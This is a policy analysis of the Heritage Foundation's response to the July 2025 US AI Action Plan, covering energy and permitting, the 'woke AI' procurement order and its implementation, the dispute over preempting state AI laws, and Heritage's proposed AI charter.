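# The Heritage Foundation's response to the July 2025 AI Action Plan

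## The plan, the three orders and Heritage's first statement

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term. The plan recommends more than 90 actions that federal agencies could take to help the United States stay ahead of China and other rivals in artificial intelligence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, praised the plan the same day in a statement that did not mention state AI laws or export controls, the federal rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods abroad. Within weeks, Heritage staff were objecting to the plan's treatment of state AI laws. They later used its passages on export controls to argue against selling advanced AI chips to China.

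### The plan's origin and legal standing

The plan goes back to Executive Order 14179, a written presidential instruction to federal agencies that Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Around the same time, he rescinded the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden, which the plan would later describe as the beginning of an onerous regulatory regime. The opening clause of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) says America must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a theme Heritage would pick out in July.

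Officials had 180 days to write the plan, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSET names three authors: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. On 6 February, Kratsios's office had asked the public for ideas. It received 10,068 responses by the 15 March deadline, which NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected on its page *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. CSET found many of the respondents' proposals in the finished plan.

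The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the rest of the plan follows from that premise. The plan has three parts, called pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest and covers topics from cutting federal rules to worker training and the government's own use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, the electricity grid and chip factories. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" combines two aims that can conflict, selling American AI to friendly countries and keeping advanced chips away from adversaries. Each topic has a short statement of purpose followed by a list of recommended actions, many of them assigned to a lead agency. Kratsios told reporters that there were over 90 actions, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI plan and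 orders aim to deregulate, police bias and compete* (2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of what became of them, counts 103.

The plan's proposals are only recommendations. CSET stresses that the key proposals "are just that — proposals", confined to the tools that federal agencies already have. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, calls them "nonbinding policy goals". Federal law displaces state law where the two clearly conflict, a rule known as preemption, which *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* (Jipping and Malcolm, 2025) traces to the Constitution's supremacy clause. A list of recommendations is not federal law in this sense, so the plan cannot change state law. At most, it could suggest indirect pressure against state AI laws, chiefly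 through discretionary federal grants.

The plan also cannot spend money. Congress appropriates federal funds, and an agency acting on the plan has to work with what Congress has already given it. According to the Wilson Center's audit, by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work was continuing on nine, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence. Agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that depended on construction, appropriations or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

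On the day of the launch Trump also signed three executive orders, and these, unlike the plan, do direct the agencies to act:

- Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the woke AI order), sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies buy.
- Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", speeds up permits for large data centres and their power supply, and makes federal land available for them.
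- Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", tells the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling packages of American hardware, models and software abroad.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the permitting order is aimed at data centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new electric load. None of the three orders dealt with state AI laws or tightened the controls on chips. Trump addressed state AI laws in a separate order in December 2025.

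### Who speaks for Heritage

Most of what Heritage published on the plan came from its Center for Technology and the Human Person. When Heritage appointed Bret Swanson as the centre's director in June 2026, it said the centre works on emerging technologies with an emphasis on "human flourishing, safety, and traditional American values" (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Wesley Hodges was acting director in July 2025. Daniel Cochrane, who wrote with Hodges on state laws, was a senior research associate and has since left (Heritage Foundation, *Daniel Cochrane*). Annie Chestnut Tutor, a policy analyst who had spent eight years on the staff of the US Senate (Heritage Foundation, *Annie Chestnut Tutor*), and Autumn Dorsey, listed as a visiting research associate (Heritage Foundation, *Autumn Dorsey*), also worked on technology policy there.

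The centre's membership has changed enough since then that its 2026 papers may not reflect its views in 2025. Dean Ball, for example, joined Heritage as a visiting fellow in March 2026 (Heritage Foundation, 2026). He had been senior policy adviser on AI at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinated the plan (House Science Committee, 2026).

Heritage's Asian Studies Center covers China, and therefore the question of chip sales. Heritage Action, a separate organisation, is the foundation's lobbying arm in Congress. Thomas Jipping was a senior fellow at Heritage's Edwin Meese III Center for Legal and Judicial Studies, and John Malcolm was its director, when they published their article on Trump's December order.

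That article appeared on 18 December 2025. Within days, Heritage's entire legal leadership and staff had left, along with its economic and data teams, according to a press release quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Heritage Foundation Suffers Defections as MAGA Tensions Grow* (2025). The release came from their new employer, Advancing American Freedom, a group founded by former Vice President Mike Pence. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Malcolm would start an Edwin Meese III Institute for the Rule of Law there. But Cully Stimson, the Meese Center's deputy director, left in December and was back at Heritage by mid-January, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The article by Jipping and Malcolm is best read as the view of Heritage's lawyers at the end of 2025, and is weak evidence for what its legal staff have thought since.

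The kind of publication also affects how far a statement commits Heritage. A news release commits the institution publicly because it goes out in its name, but it is usually short and gives few reasons. A signed article commits primarily its authors and tends to contain more of the reasoning. Heritage's website files such articles as "commentary", including some first published elsewhere. *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane, 2025), for example, was written for Compact Magazine. An article signed by the acting director of the responsible centre comes close to a statement of that centre's position, but it lacks the standing of a release or a formal letter. The Heritage Foundation (2025) sent one such letter to the Education Department that August about AI in schools, and its writer speaks "on behalf of the center". A web search found no comparable Heritage letter among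 the responses to the White House's request for ideas, but that is far from a check of all 10,068.

Several of the relevant articles, including the one by Jipping and Malcolm, appeared in The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage launched in 2014 and spun off in 2024. The foundation's trustees approved the split unanimously, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily Signal goes independent from Heritage, vows ‘TRUTH’ in liberal bias era* (2024). The site's editor, Robert Bluey, announced the change on 3 June 2024, and in *Independent and Ambitious* (Bluey, 2024) he promised that it would keep to the same conservative principles. The Daily Signal's *Our Story* now describes the outlet as "legally separate from Heritage", with its own board and leadership. A Heritage fellow's 2025 article there is therefore a signed piece in a friendly outside publication, connected to Heritage through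 the author's job.

### The release of 23 July 2025

FedScoop reported that industry groups were mostly pleased with the plan on launch day, while civil society organisations were critical, especially of the provisions on state laws and bias. Heritage praised the plan without reservation. Its short release consists mainly of a statement by Hodges, who described the plan as "a call for a new industrial renaissance" and said the administration deserved credit for leading it (Heritage Foundation, 2025).

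His most concrete praise was for computing infrastructure. He said the plan "charts the course for building significant domestic compute infrastructure", compute being the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. That is a fair account of the plan's second pillar. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, includes proposals to exempt more data centre work from lengthy environmental review, widen access to the FAST-41 fast-track permitting process, and open federal land to developers. Under these proposals, the government mostly removes obstacles, and private companies have to do the building. A year later, the Wilson Center could point to the first projects on the fast track but not to any completed data centre that it could credit to the plan.

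Hodges also credited the plan with "expanding energy capacity". The AI Action Plan says that American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, and it calls for connecting new sources of power quickly. Besides this expansion, it calls for keeping existing power plants from closing early and getting more electricity through existing lines.

Hodges gave the plan more credit on chips than its text warrants. He spoke of "increasing domestic advanced semiconductor manufacturing", and the plan does say that America must bring chip-making home, but it attaches only two sets of actions to that aim. The Commerce Department's CHIPS office, which runs the subsidy programme for chip factories, should seek a good return for taxpayers and drop extraneous conditions, while agencies streamline the rules that slow manufacturing. The department should also review its grants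 and research programmes so that they bring AI tools into chip-making faster. Neither set comes with new money or a production target, and neither singles out the most advanced chips. Hodges did not mention subsidies, which conservatives have found hard to like. Heritage's long research paper on AI policy, *Technology and the Human Person* (2026), later called the goal of the CHIPS Act sound but noted that many had questioned "the vehicle of giant subsidies".

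Hodges next said that the plan emphasises that American AI "must be developed free of ideological bias". This describes the aim accurately and closely follows the wording of the January order, but the means are much narrower. The government would change its purchasing rules so that it contracts only with developers of leading language models who keep them objective, and it would remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity policies from a federal guide to managing AI risks. A company that sells nothing to the government could still build whatever model it liked. Hodges does not mention this limit, and someone who read only the release might suppose that the administration meant to set a rule for all American AI.

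His last substantive claim was that under the plan, working families would be "benefited and not left behind". The closest passage in the plan promises a "worker-first AI agenda". Its recommendations include training in AI skills, guidance to let employers reimburse some of that training tax-free, rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a research hub at the Labor Department to track AI's effects on employment. These all concern people as employees. The plan recommends no action to protect children who use AI products, a subject that Hodges and Cochrane raised two weeks later when they defended the states' power to legislate.

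Hodges closed by offering to help the administration "align this technology with human flourishing". The White House plan also used the phrase, and CSET quotes its promise of a golden age of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". At Heritage the words have a more particular sense. When Heritage promoted a set of family-friendly technology policies, one of the proposal's authors said that people must direct technology as a tool of human flourishing "lest we become slaves to it". On that view, a technology that makes the country richer and stronger can still fall short if it damages family life. Hodges's closing line may be simple courtesy or a first sign of what Heritage's people would hold the administration to, though nothing else in the release supports the second reading.

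Heritage did not mention state AI laws in the release, although the plan proposed limiting some federal funding to states with AI rules the administration considered burdensome. Cochrane, a member of Heritage's technology staff, had already defended state legislation in a Fox News opinion piece, calling the states "our laboratories of democracy" and key to America's AI future. Weeks before the plan's launch, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, attacked the plan's state provisions on launch day. Heritage waited until August, when Hodges and Cochrane pointed out that the administration had not specified how it would decide which states regulated too heavily. They wrote that the plan, "though mighty, has limited authority", and that Congress would have to work with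 the states.

The release also doesn't mention chip sales to China. It names the plan's third pillar as background but doesn't discuss its contents, including the argument that the United States should deny its adversaries advanced computing power. Neither omission is strong evidence of Heritage's views, because a short statement issued on the day a friendly administration launched its plan was unlikely to include dissent, and Heritage could leave a provision out of its praise without opposing it. But the release can't be read as an endorsement of the whole plan either, because Hodges applauded only the building programme, the stand against bias and the promise to workers, and Heritage had not yet taken a public position on the rest.

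## What Heritage endorsed: energy, fewer federal rules and politically neutral AI

Heritage's July praise for new energy capacity and unbiased AI echoed an argument its staff had made earlier. Daniel Cochrane and Autumn Dorsey wrote *“Green Computing” and Woke AI Is a Gift to China* for the Washington Examiner in March 2025, and Heritage also posted the essay on its website. They argued that Western governments and technology companies were handicapping themselves against China by restricting energy for the sake of the climate and by tuning AI models to progressive ideas.

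### The March 2025 essay

The essay starts with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model that Cochrane and Dorsey considered roughly equal to o1, one of OpenAI's most advanced systems at the time. They wrote that Chinese law requires AI companies to build Communist Party propaganda into their models, and that investigative reporters had found R1 censoring topics such as Tiananmen Square and the oppression of the Uyghurs. They feared that Chinese software would spread into Western banking, hiring, search and social media and give the party quiet influence there.

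On energy, Heritage criticized European climate policy. It singled out Green Digital Action, an initiative that wanted technology companies to cut their carbon emissions by 45% by 2030, and said such goals could deprive Western developers of power. It concluded that "we need vastly more carbon, not less".

The figures behind this are weak. The essay cites an estimate that training GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, took 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts, the threshold in Trump's later permitting order, would use that much in three weeks. The essay also states that AI models could increase global energy demand by 26% to 36% a year. That can't be right, since world demand would double in three years at 26% a year. The range is plausible only as growth in AI's own consumption. Even a sound forecast would only show a need for electricity, which doesn't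 have to come from fossil fuels, and the essay doesn't compare fuels.

Cochrane and Dorsey's main evidence of ideological tuning is a 2024 report commissioned by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that includes the United States. The report called for "affirmative action across the AI ecosystem", which they read as a euphemism for making models censor their answers. They pointed to absurd results that such tuning had already produced, including black Nazis and female popes. They argued that it makes a model less truthful and less useful, and gives up the West's advantage over Chinese companies that have to please the Communist Party.

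DeepSeek is an awkward example for that last claim. If R1 matched o1 while carrying the party's censorship, political tuning can't have held it back much, and the authors wrote only that heavy censorship "may" slow development. Their point about accuracy is stronger, because a distorted answer about history serves the user badly regardless of what is happening in China.

### Power, permits and federal rules

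Both the essay and the plan opposed climate policy, but only the plan proposed administrative tools. In a passage quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams, the White House promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape". It said the federal permitting system made it almost impossible to build fast enough. Its proposed exemptions from environmental review included new categorical exclusions under the National Environmental Policy Act, each of which lets an agency skip the full study for a class of projects.

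The plan also put the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, in charge of a government-wide effort to "identify, revise, or repeal regulations", according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Heritage's support for this was more general. Cochrane and Dorsey had attacked heavy-handed regulation, but mostly Europe's, and in July Hodges did not mention repealing federal rules. The closest statement in the Heritage Foundation release is a background note that Heritage had long argued for "freer access to these tools" while protecting Americans' safety and security. The note is sympathetic to the aim but doesn't commit Heritage to any particular repeal.

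A year later, much of the resistance to data centres was local. *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that companies had cancelled or delayed half of all planned data centre construction at the start of 2026. In a March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Legislators in 12 states had introduced temporary bans on construction, and at least 54 local bans had passed.

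Dorsey and Sarah Wagoner, a Heritage energy analyst, wanted Congress to make permanent a tax rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of a new building at once instead of spreading it over as many as 39 years. The current rule covers only projects that start construction before 2029 and enter service by 2031. They also wanted to speed up grid connections, which took an average of five years, and to give developers more freedom to build their own power supply. Their position on fuel was more careful than the 2025 essay's. They still criticised subsidies for wind and solar, but they counted nuclear plants, which they called clean, alongside gas and coal as the reliable sources that data centres need. They urged local governments to replace bans with clear rules and did not ask Washington to overrule them.

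In a September 2026 Heritage commentary, *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, Edward Owen attributed part of the opposition to data centres to China. He wrote that people linked to the Chinese Communist Party had "aggressively amplified" American critics of data centres while Beijing subsidised its own data centres (Owen 2026). His best evidence is a New York Times report that Chinese actors had used ChatGPT to make comic strips about greedy data centre owners and tried to pass them off as the work of a Maryland news outlet. He also cites a Bitcoin Policy Institute study of campaign funding. His third example, a visit to the Capitol by two Chinese academics who called for AI safety, is much weaker because he offers only doubts about their sincerity.

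Owen shows that some people tried to influence the debate, but he does not show how many Americans they persuaded. He concedes that the propaganda won't derail the administration's efforts, and asks state officials to learn to distinguish it from "organic political debate". Dorsey and Wagoner had also acknowledged that not every opponent was being manipulated. Both articles are signed commentary, and Heritage's website now lists Dorsey and Owen as former analysts.

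### The woke AI order

Trump's order of 23 July 2025 turned the complaint about ideological tuning into a condition of federal purchasing. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as the main threat to reliable AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*.

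The order tells agency heads to buy only language models that developers have built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

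The exception at the end of the second principle means that, in practice, a company could build in a political judgment and still comply, provided that it was open about it. The order lets a company meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything), its specifications or its test results.

The order applies to purchases by executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It does not apply to Congress, the courts or state governments. It covers models that generate natural-language responses, although its leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for images. OMB was to give agencies factors to consider when deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of model, including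 those that only make images. It was also to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate.

OMB had 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to issue guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, signed the memo three weeks late, on 11 December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put the principles into new contracts, amend old ones where practicable, and update purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. Agencies also had to give staff a way to report answers that broke the principles. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot for the public, an agency can ask for more, including the system prompt, the content filters, and the results of tests that compare a model's answers to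 paired political questions.

Vought did not set a score that a model must reach or give examples of neutral answers. Hickok (2026) objected on the legal site Lawfare that this leaves vendors largely to evaluate themselves, and she also found the scrutiny of existing contracts weak. But the order had told OMB to avoid being too prescriptive, and a detailed federal list of correct answers would have been harder to defend as neutral.

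The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, then spent most of 2026 trying to write the principles into a standard contract clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required companies to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to disclose, and made a company that lost its contract for breaking the principles liable for the reasonable cost of removing its system. It also left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see, so the draft, read literally, was stricter than the order.

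The June redraft went further. It would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, without the softer wording about effort, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA removed the reference to DEI and banned manipulation in favour of ideological dogma in general. The agency would have had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a company. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected.

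GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan judgments and most mentions of the principles, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factually and put accuracy first, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The clause therefore keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but very little of the neutrality duty. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause is binding policy for now, but GSA must still put it through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

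The Pentagon has kept closer to the order's wording. On 20 October its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded buyers that compliance with both principles was mandatory and sent them template contract language that they could adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company could face different terms depending on which part of the government was buying.

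### Who decides what is neutral

Heritage does not appear to have published a detailed analysis of the order. Its institutional support is limited to the clause about ideological bias in Hodges's statement. The reasons have to be taken from Cochrane and Dorsey's essay, which cites accuracy, free speech and competition with China. Heritage authors have also proposed bias mitigation as a condition of an "AI charter", an optional licence that would give a company some legal protection.

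A Heritage academy fellow did defend the order, in a personal article for the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection. *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* recalls that Google's Gemini, when asked whether George Washington was white or black, called his racial identity a "complex and nuanced topic". The fellow concluded that keeping publicly funded AI accurate and balanced was essential. Washington's race is a settled fact, so the truth-seeking principle covers this case without the neutrality principle.

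The neutrality principle would be harder to apply if a federal employee asked a model why black and white Americans earn different wages on average. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, so an answer that used them to explain part of the gap might break the principle. But the definition also includes the suppression of factual information about race, so an answer that left out the evidence on discrimination might break it too. A careful answer could set out the competing explanations and how uncertain each one is, but someone would still have to decide which were serious enough to include.

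Under the order, a government official judges whether a model is politically neutral. The company documents its own model, agency staff can report answers they think are biased, and the agency decides whether to keep the contract. The order provides no independent reviewer and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A company that thought a decision was unfair would have to rely on its contract or on other law, including the Constitution.

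Conservatives who trust this administration to define "ideological dogmas" have reason to worry about the next one, which would inherit this power. A new president could rewrite the order or interpret the term differently, and might decide that doubt about climate science was a dogma and that the wage answer needed more about discrimination. Unless OMB extends it, Vought's memo expires in December 2027, more than a year before Trump's term ends, but the right to test for ideological content is in GSA's clause and does not depend on that date. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that such content "could mean very different things to different people" (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*).

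R Street, a free-market think tank that liked most of the plan, made the same objection at the time. It argued that neither "top-down" nor "bias" has a formal definition, which leaves this and future administrations wide leeway. It also found that "misinformation" and "climate change", two of the terms the plan called for removing from the federal guide to AI risks, did not appear in the guide. Still, R Street thought the order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment or change the course of the market, because the order doesn't directly regulate how companies build or use models.

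Before the plan existed, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute warned in a comment to the White House that efforts to combat ideological bias could stifle experimentation, and advised the administration to oppose bias imposed by governments instead. After the launch, Cato's Matthew Mittelsteadt called the policy the plan's "biggest error", according to FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*. He said that if the policy did shape American models, foreign customers would not want products that reflected another government's whims. Cochrane and Dorsey, by contrast, had expected politically neutral models to help the United States against China.

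The order tries to address such worries by covering only what the government buys. It states that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". A government has to choose its tools somehow, and it can reasonably refuse ones that get history wrong. But some of the order's supporters hoped for a much wider effect. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped Sacks define "woke AI", wrote in City Journal that federal contracting requirements would "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". He also wrote that every AI company has to choose some set of values for its models, which makes it hard to see what a neutral model would be.

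How far the pressure spreads depends partly on whether companies change their models for everyone or only for federal users. GSA's March draft would have tested a system as configured for the government, so a company might have passed by giving federal employees a different system prompt. That would ease Mittelsteadt's worry about foreign customers, but it would fall well short of Cochrane and Dorsey's call for companies as well as governments to reject woke AI "in all its forms".

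## State AI laws: Heritage's main objection and its alternative

Heritage's staff disagreed with the AI Action Plan most clearly over state laws. They had spent June 2025 fighting a proposal in Congress to suspend most state AI laws for ten years, and they also objected to the milder pressure on states that the plan suggested in July.

The argument is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Thayer (2026), in *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety*, distinguishes three degrees of preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. Conflict preemption displaces only state laws that directly interfere with federal law. Under field preemption, Congress bars states from regulating most of a subject, as it has done with airline safety.

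### The plan's passage and the moratorium before it

The White House wrote in the plan that federal AI money should not go to "states with burdensome AI regulations". In the same sentence, according to AGORA's copy, it added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Under the plan, the Office of Management and Budget would get agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funds, and to limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Withholding a grant does not preempt a state's law, but a state that keeps its law could lose federal money.

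Trump went further in his speech at the launch, calling for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, quoted the line with approval in his testimony to a House subcommittee that September (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). His testimony is a good guide to the case against Heritage's position.

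The plan's passage on state AI laws was much milder than the moratorium that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. The House version of the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" for ten years. The Senate version made the ban a condition of receiving broadband money. There were exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. Even so, the Institute for Law & AI found the scope unusual. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it preempted state laws on "rates, routes, or services" rather than every state law that regulated aeroplanes.

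In his Fox News opinion piece, *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane, 2025), Cochrane objected first to that breadth. He thought "automated decision systems" could include TikTok's For You feed. At least 12 states had laws requiring parental consent or age checks for minors on such platforms, and he feared the moratorium would suspend those too. He also objected that Congress was offering no federal safeguards in return. While Congress had not acted, Tennessee had protected musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, and Utah had required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI.

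Annie Chestnut Tutor (2025) wrote in *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* that 38 states had extended their laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and that the other 12 could not do the same if they accepted the broadband money. This is not her strongest example, because the exception for generally applicable laws might have protected a ban that covered such material regardless of the tool used to produce it.

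Tutor's point about which states would give in to the pressure is better. The broadband programme was worth $42.45 billion, and she wrote that a state could lose even money already committed to it. California, with a $325 billion budget, could refuse its share and keep regulating, but a small state with a $4 billion budget could not. An equal fiftieth of the programme would be about $850 million, which is a quarter of one per cent of California's yearly budget and a fifth of the small state's, though real grants differ by state and cover several years. The moratorium would therefore have restrained small conservative states but not California, the large progressive state its supporters most wanted to stop. Tutor wrote before the plan came out, but the same objection applies to the plan's funding passage.

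The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium despite what R Street described as a compromise to save it. Cochrane believed that California and Colorado were imposing "European-style AI regulations" that hurt small companies and open-source developers, and he had wanted Congress to put "narrow, targeted limits" on bills modelled on theirs. He did not say how to distinguish laws like Colorado's from laws like Utah's.

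More broadly, he argued that states are laboratories where legislators can try out rules and the rest of the country can learn from the results. Thierer replied that this fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone. California had almost 50 AI bills pending and New York more than 130, and companies across the country would have to comply with the strictest. Thierer's argument is strong for rules on how developers build a model, since a company can hardly train a different one for each state. It is weaker for a law like Utah's, because a company can show a notice to users in one state but not another.

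Thierer wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of the most advanced models and their developers, along with state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. States would still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. His position on California and Colorado was therefore close to Cochrane's. They differed mainly over state laws aimed at particular AI products. Thierer wanted a federal standards agency to coordinate the definitions in new child-safety laws, and thought states should first consider gentler measures such as education.

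### The AI charter

Hodges and Cochrane responded to the plan itself on 7 August 2025, objecting that it drew no clear line between states that regulate AI too heavily and states that do not. One of their examples of common-sense regulation was safeguards on mental health chatbots, but a state with such safeguards could not tell from the plan whether they would count as prudent or burdensome.

The plan contains a partial test, which Heritage's response does not discuss. Agencies were to limit funding if a state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". For example, a federal grant for AI tutoring would be less effective in a state that banned AI tutors. But the test doesn't help with a chatbot law unrelated to the grant, and the word "may" gives officials a lot of discretion.

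As an alternative, Hodges and Cochrane proposed an AI charter for leading consumer AI products. They wanted Congress to start by authorising both the federal government and the states to grant charters. A company could then apply for a charter covering a single product or a whole model, or continue to follow each state's laws. To qualify, it would have to meet the granting government's standards on transparency, child safety, payment for content, care of data, ideological bias and "alignment with user values". In return, it would get some protection from civil lawsuits, and other states could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on issues the charter covered. The system would also include federal minimum protections.

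They gave the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Suppose Texas grants Grok a charter that covers child safety but not privacy, and California has stricter laws on both. Grok would follow the Texas standard on child safety even when a child in Los Angeles was using it, but it would still have to follow California's privacy law. A rival chatbot with no charter would have to follow both California laws. If the child came to harm, the charter might limit what the family could sue for.

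The charter is therefore also a form of preemption, although Congress would override California's law only for companies that asked. This is hard to reconcile with Cochrane's argument in June, when he praised the states for "democratically accountable solutions", because Californians can't vote out the Texas officials who would set the rules for their children's chatbots.

Hodges and Cochrane compared charters to incorporation law, which lets a company incorporate in Delaware and do business anywhere. But by their own account, Delaware's law then governs only "certain internal affairs". The comparison therefore doesn't cover what a company's chatbot says to a child in another state, since that is not an internal affair.

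States might also compete for companies by asking less of them. Hodges and Cochrane proposed the federal minimum to prevent this "race to the bottom". They did not say what the minimum would contain, although most of the scheme depends on it. A low minimum would let companies shop for the weakest charter, while a high one would protect people well but come close to the single national rulebook they wanted to avoid. States could conceivably compete by offering more legal protection to companies that accept tougher standards, or parents might come to trust products with a strict state's charter. The article gives no evidence that companies would choose a strict state's charter.

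The charter would partly address Thierer's worry about California, since a company could escape that state's rules by getting a charter elsewhere. It would not resolve his concern about the most advanced models. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise to oversee them and access to the classified intelligence that federal officials can see, and a Texas office granting charters would lack both too.

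### The December 2025 order

Alvarez (2025) reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that in November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering a new attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill. The attempt failed in early December, and on 11 December Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

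According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, and was to withhold broadband grants from states with laws on the list. White House advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

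Hodges published *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* (Hodges, 2025) in The Daily Signal the next day. He was answering people who say that states don't need AI laws because general laws on fraud, negligence or child abuse already cover the harm. He accepted that there were "legitimate concerns" about a patchwork of state rules, and that the country needed national standards. But he gave three reasons why laws should be able to name the technology:

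- Legislators who can't name AI have to write in abstractions, which companies find easy to evade. America built electrical safety codes and did not make do with the law it had before electricity.
- Law teaches as well as punishes, and a legislature that can't mention AI can't tell citizens what its proper limits are.
- States respond to new dangers long before Congress does, and preemption stops them from correcting the law as they learn.

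All three rest on the point that lawsuits mostly come after the harm. Hodges wrote, "If you want seatbelts, you must require seatbelts."

R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, by contrast, welcomed the order and stressed that states could still enforce consumer protection and civil rights laws. Thierer had earlier quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which stated in 2024 that the state's existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI. This answers the claim that general laws leave AI unregulated, but not the seatbelt point, because a general ban on deceiving consumers doesn't specify in advance what a company's chatbot must do when a teenager mentions suicide. Thierer's better reply is that bills define "high risk" AI, and even "artificial intelligence" itself, differently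 from one state to the next, so a company may have to work out which of its products each law covers.

Hodges's criticism was also partly aimed at the summer's moratorium. He mocked the idea of winding up a set of rules and removing "the key for a decade", but the December order had no ten-year term, and he himself described it as a selective restraint.

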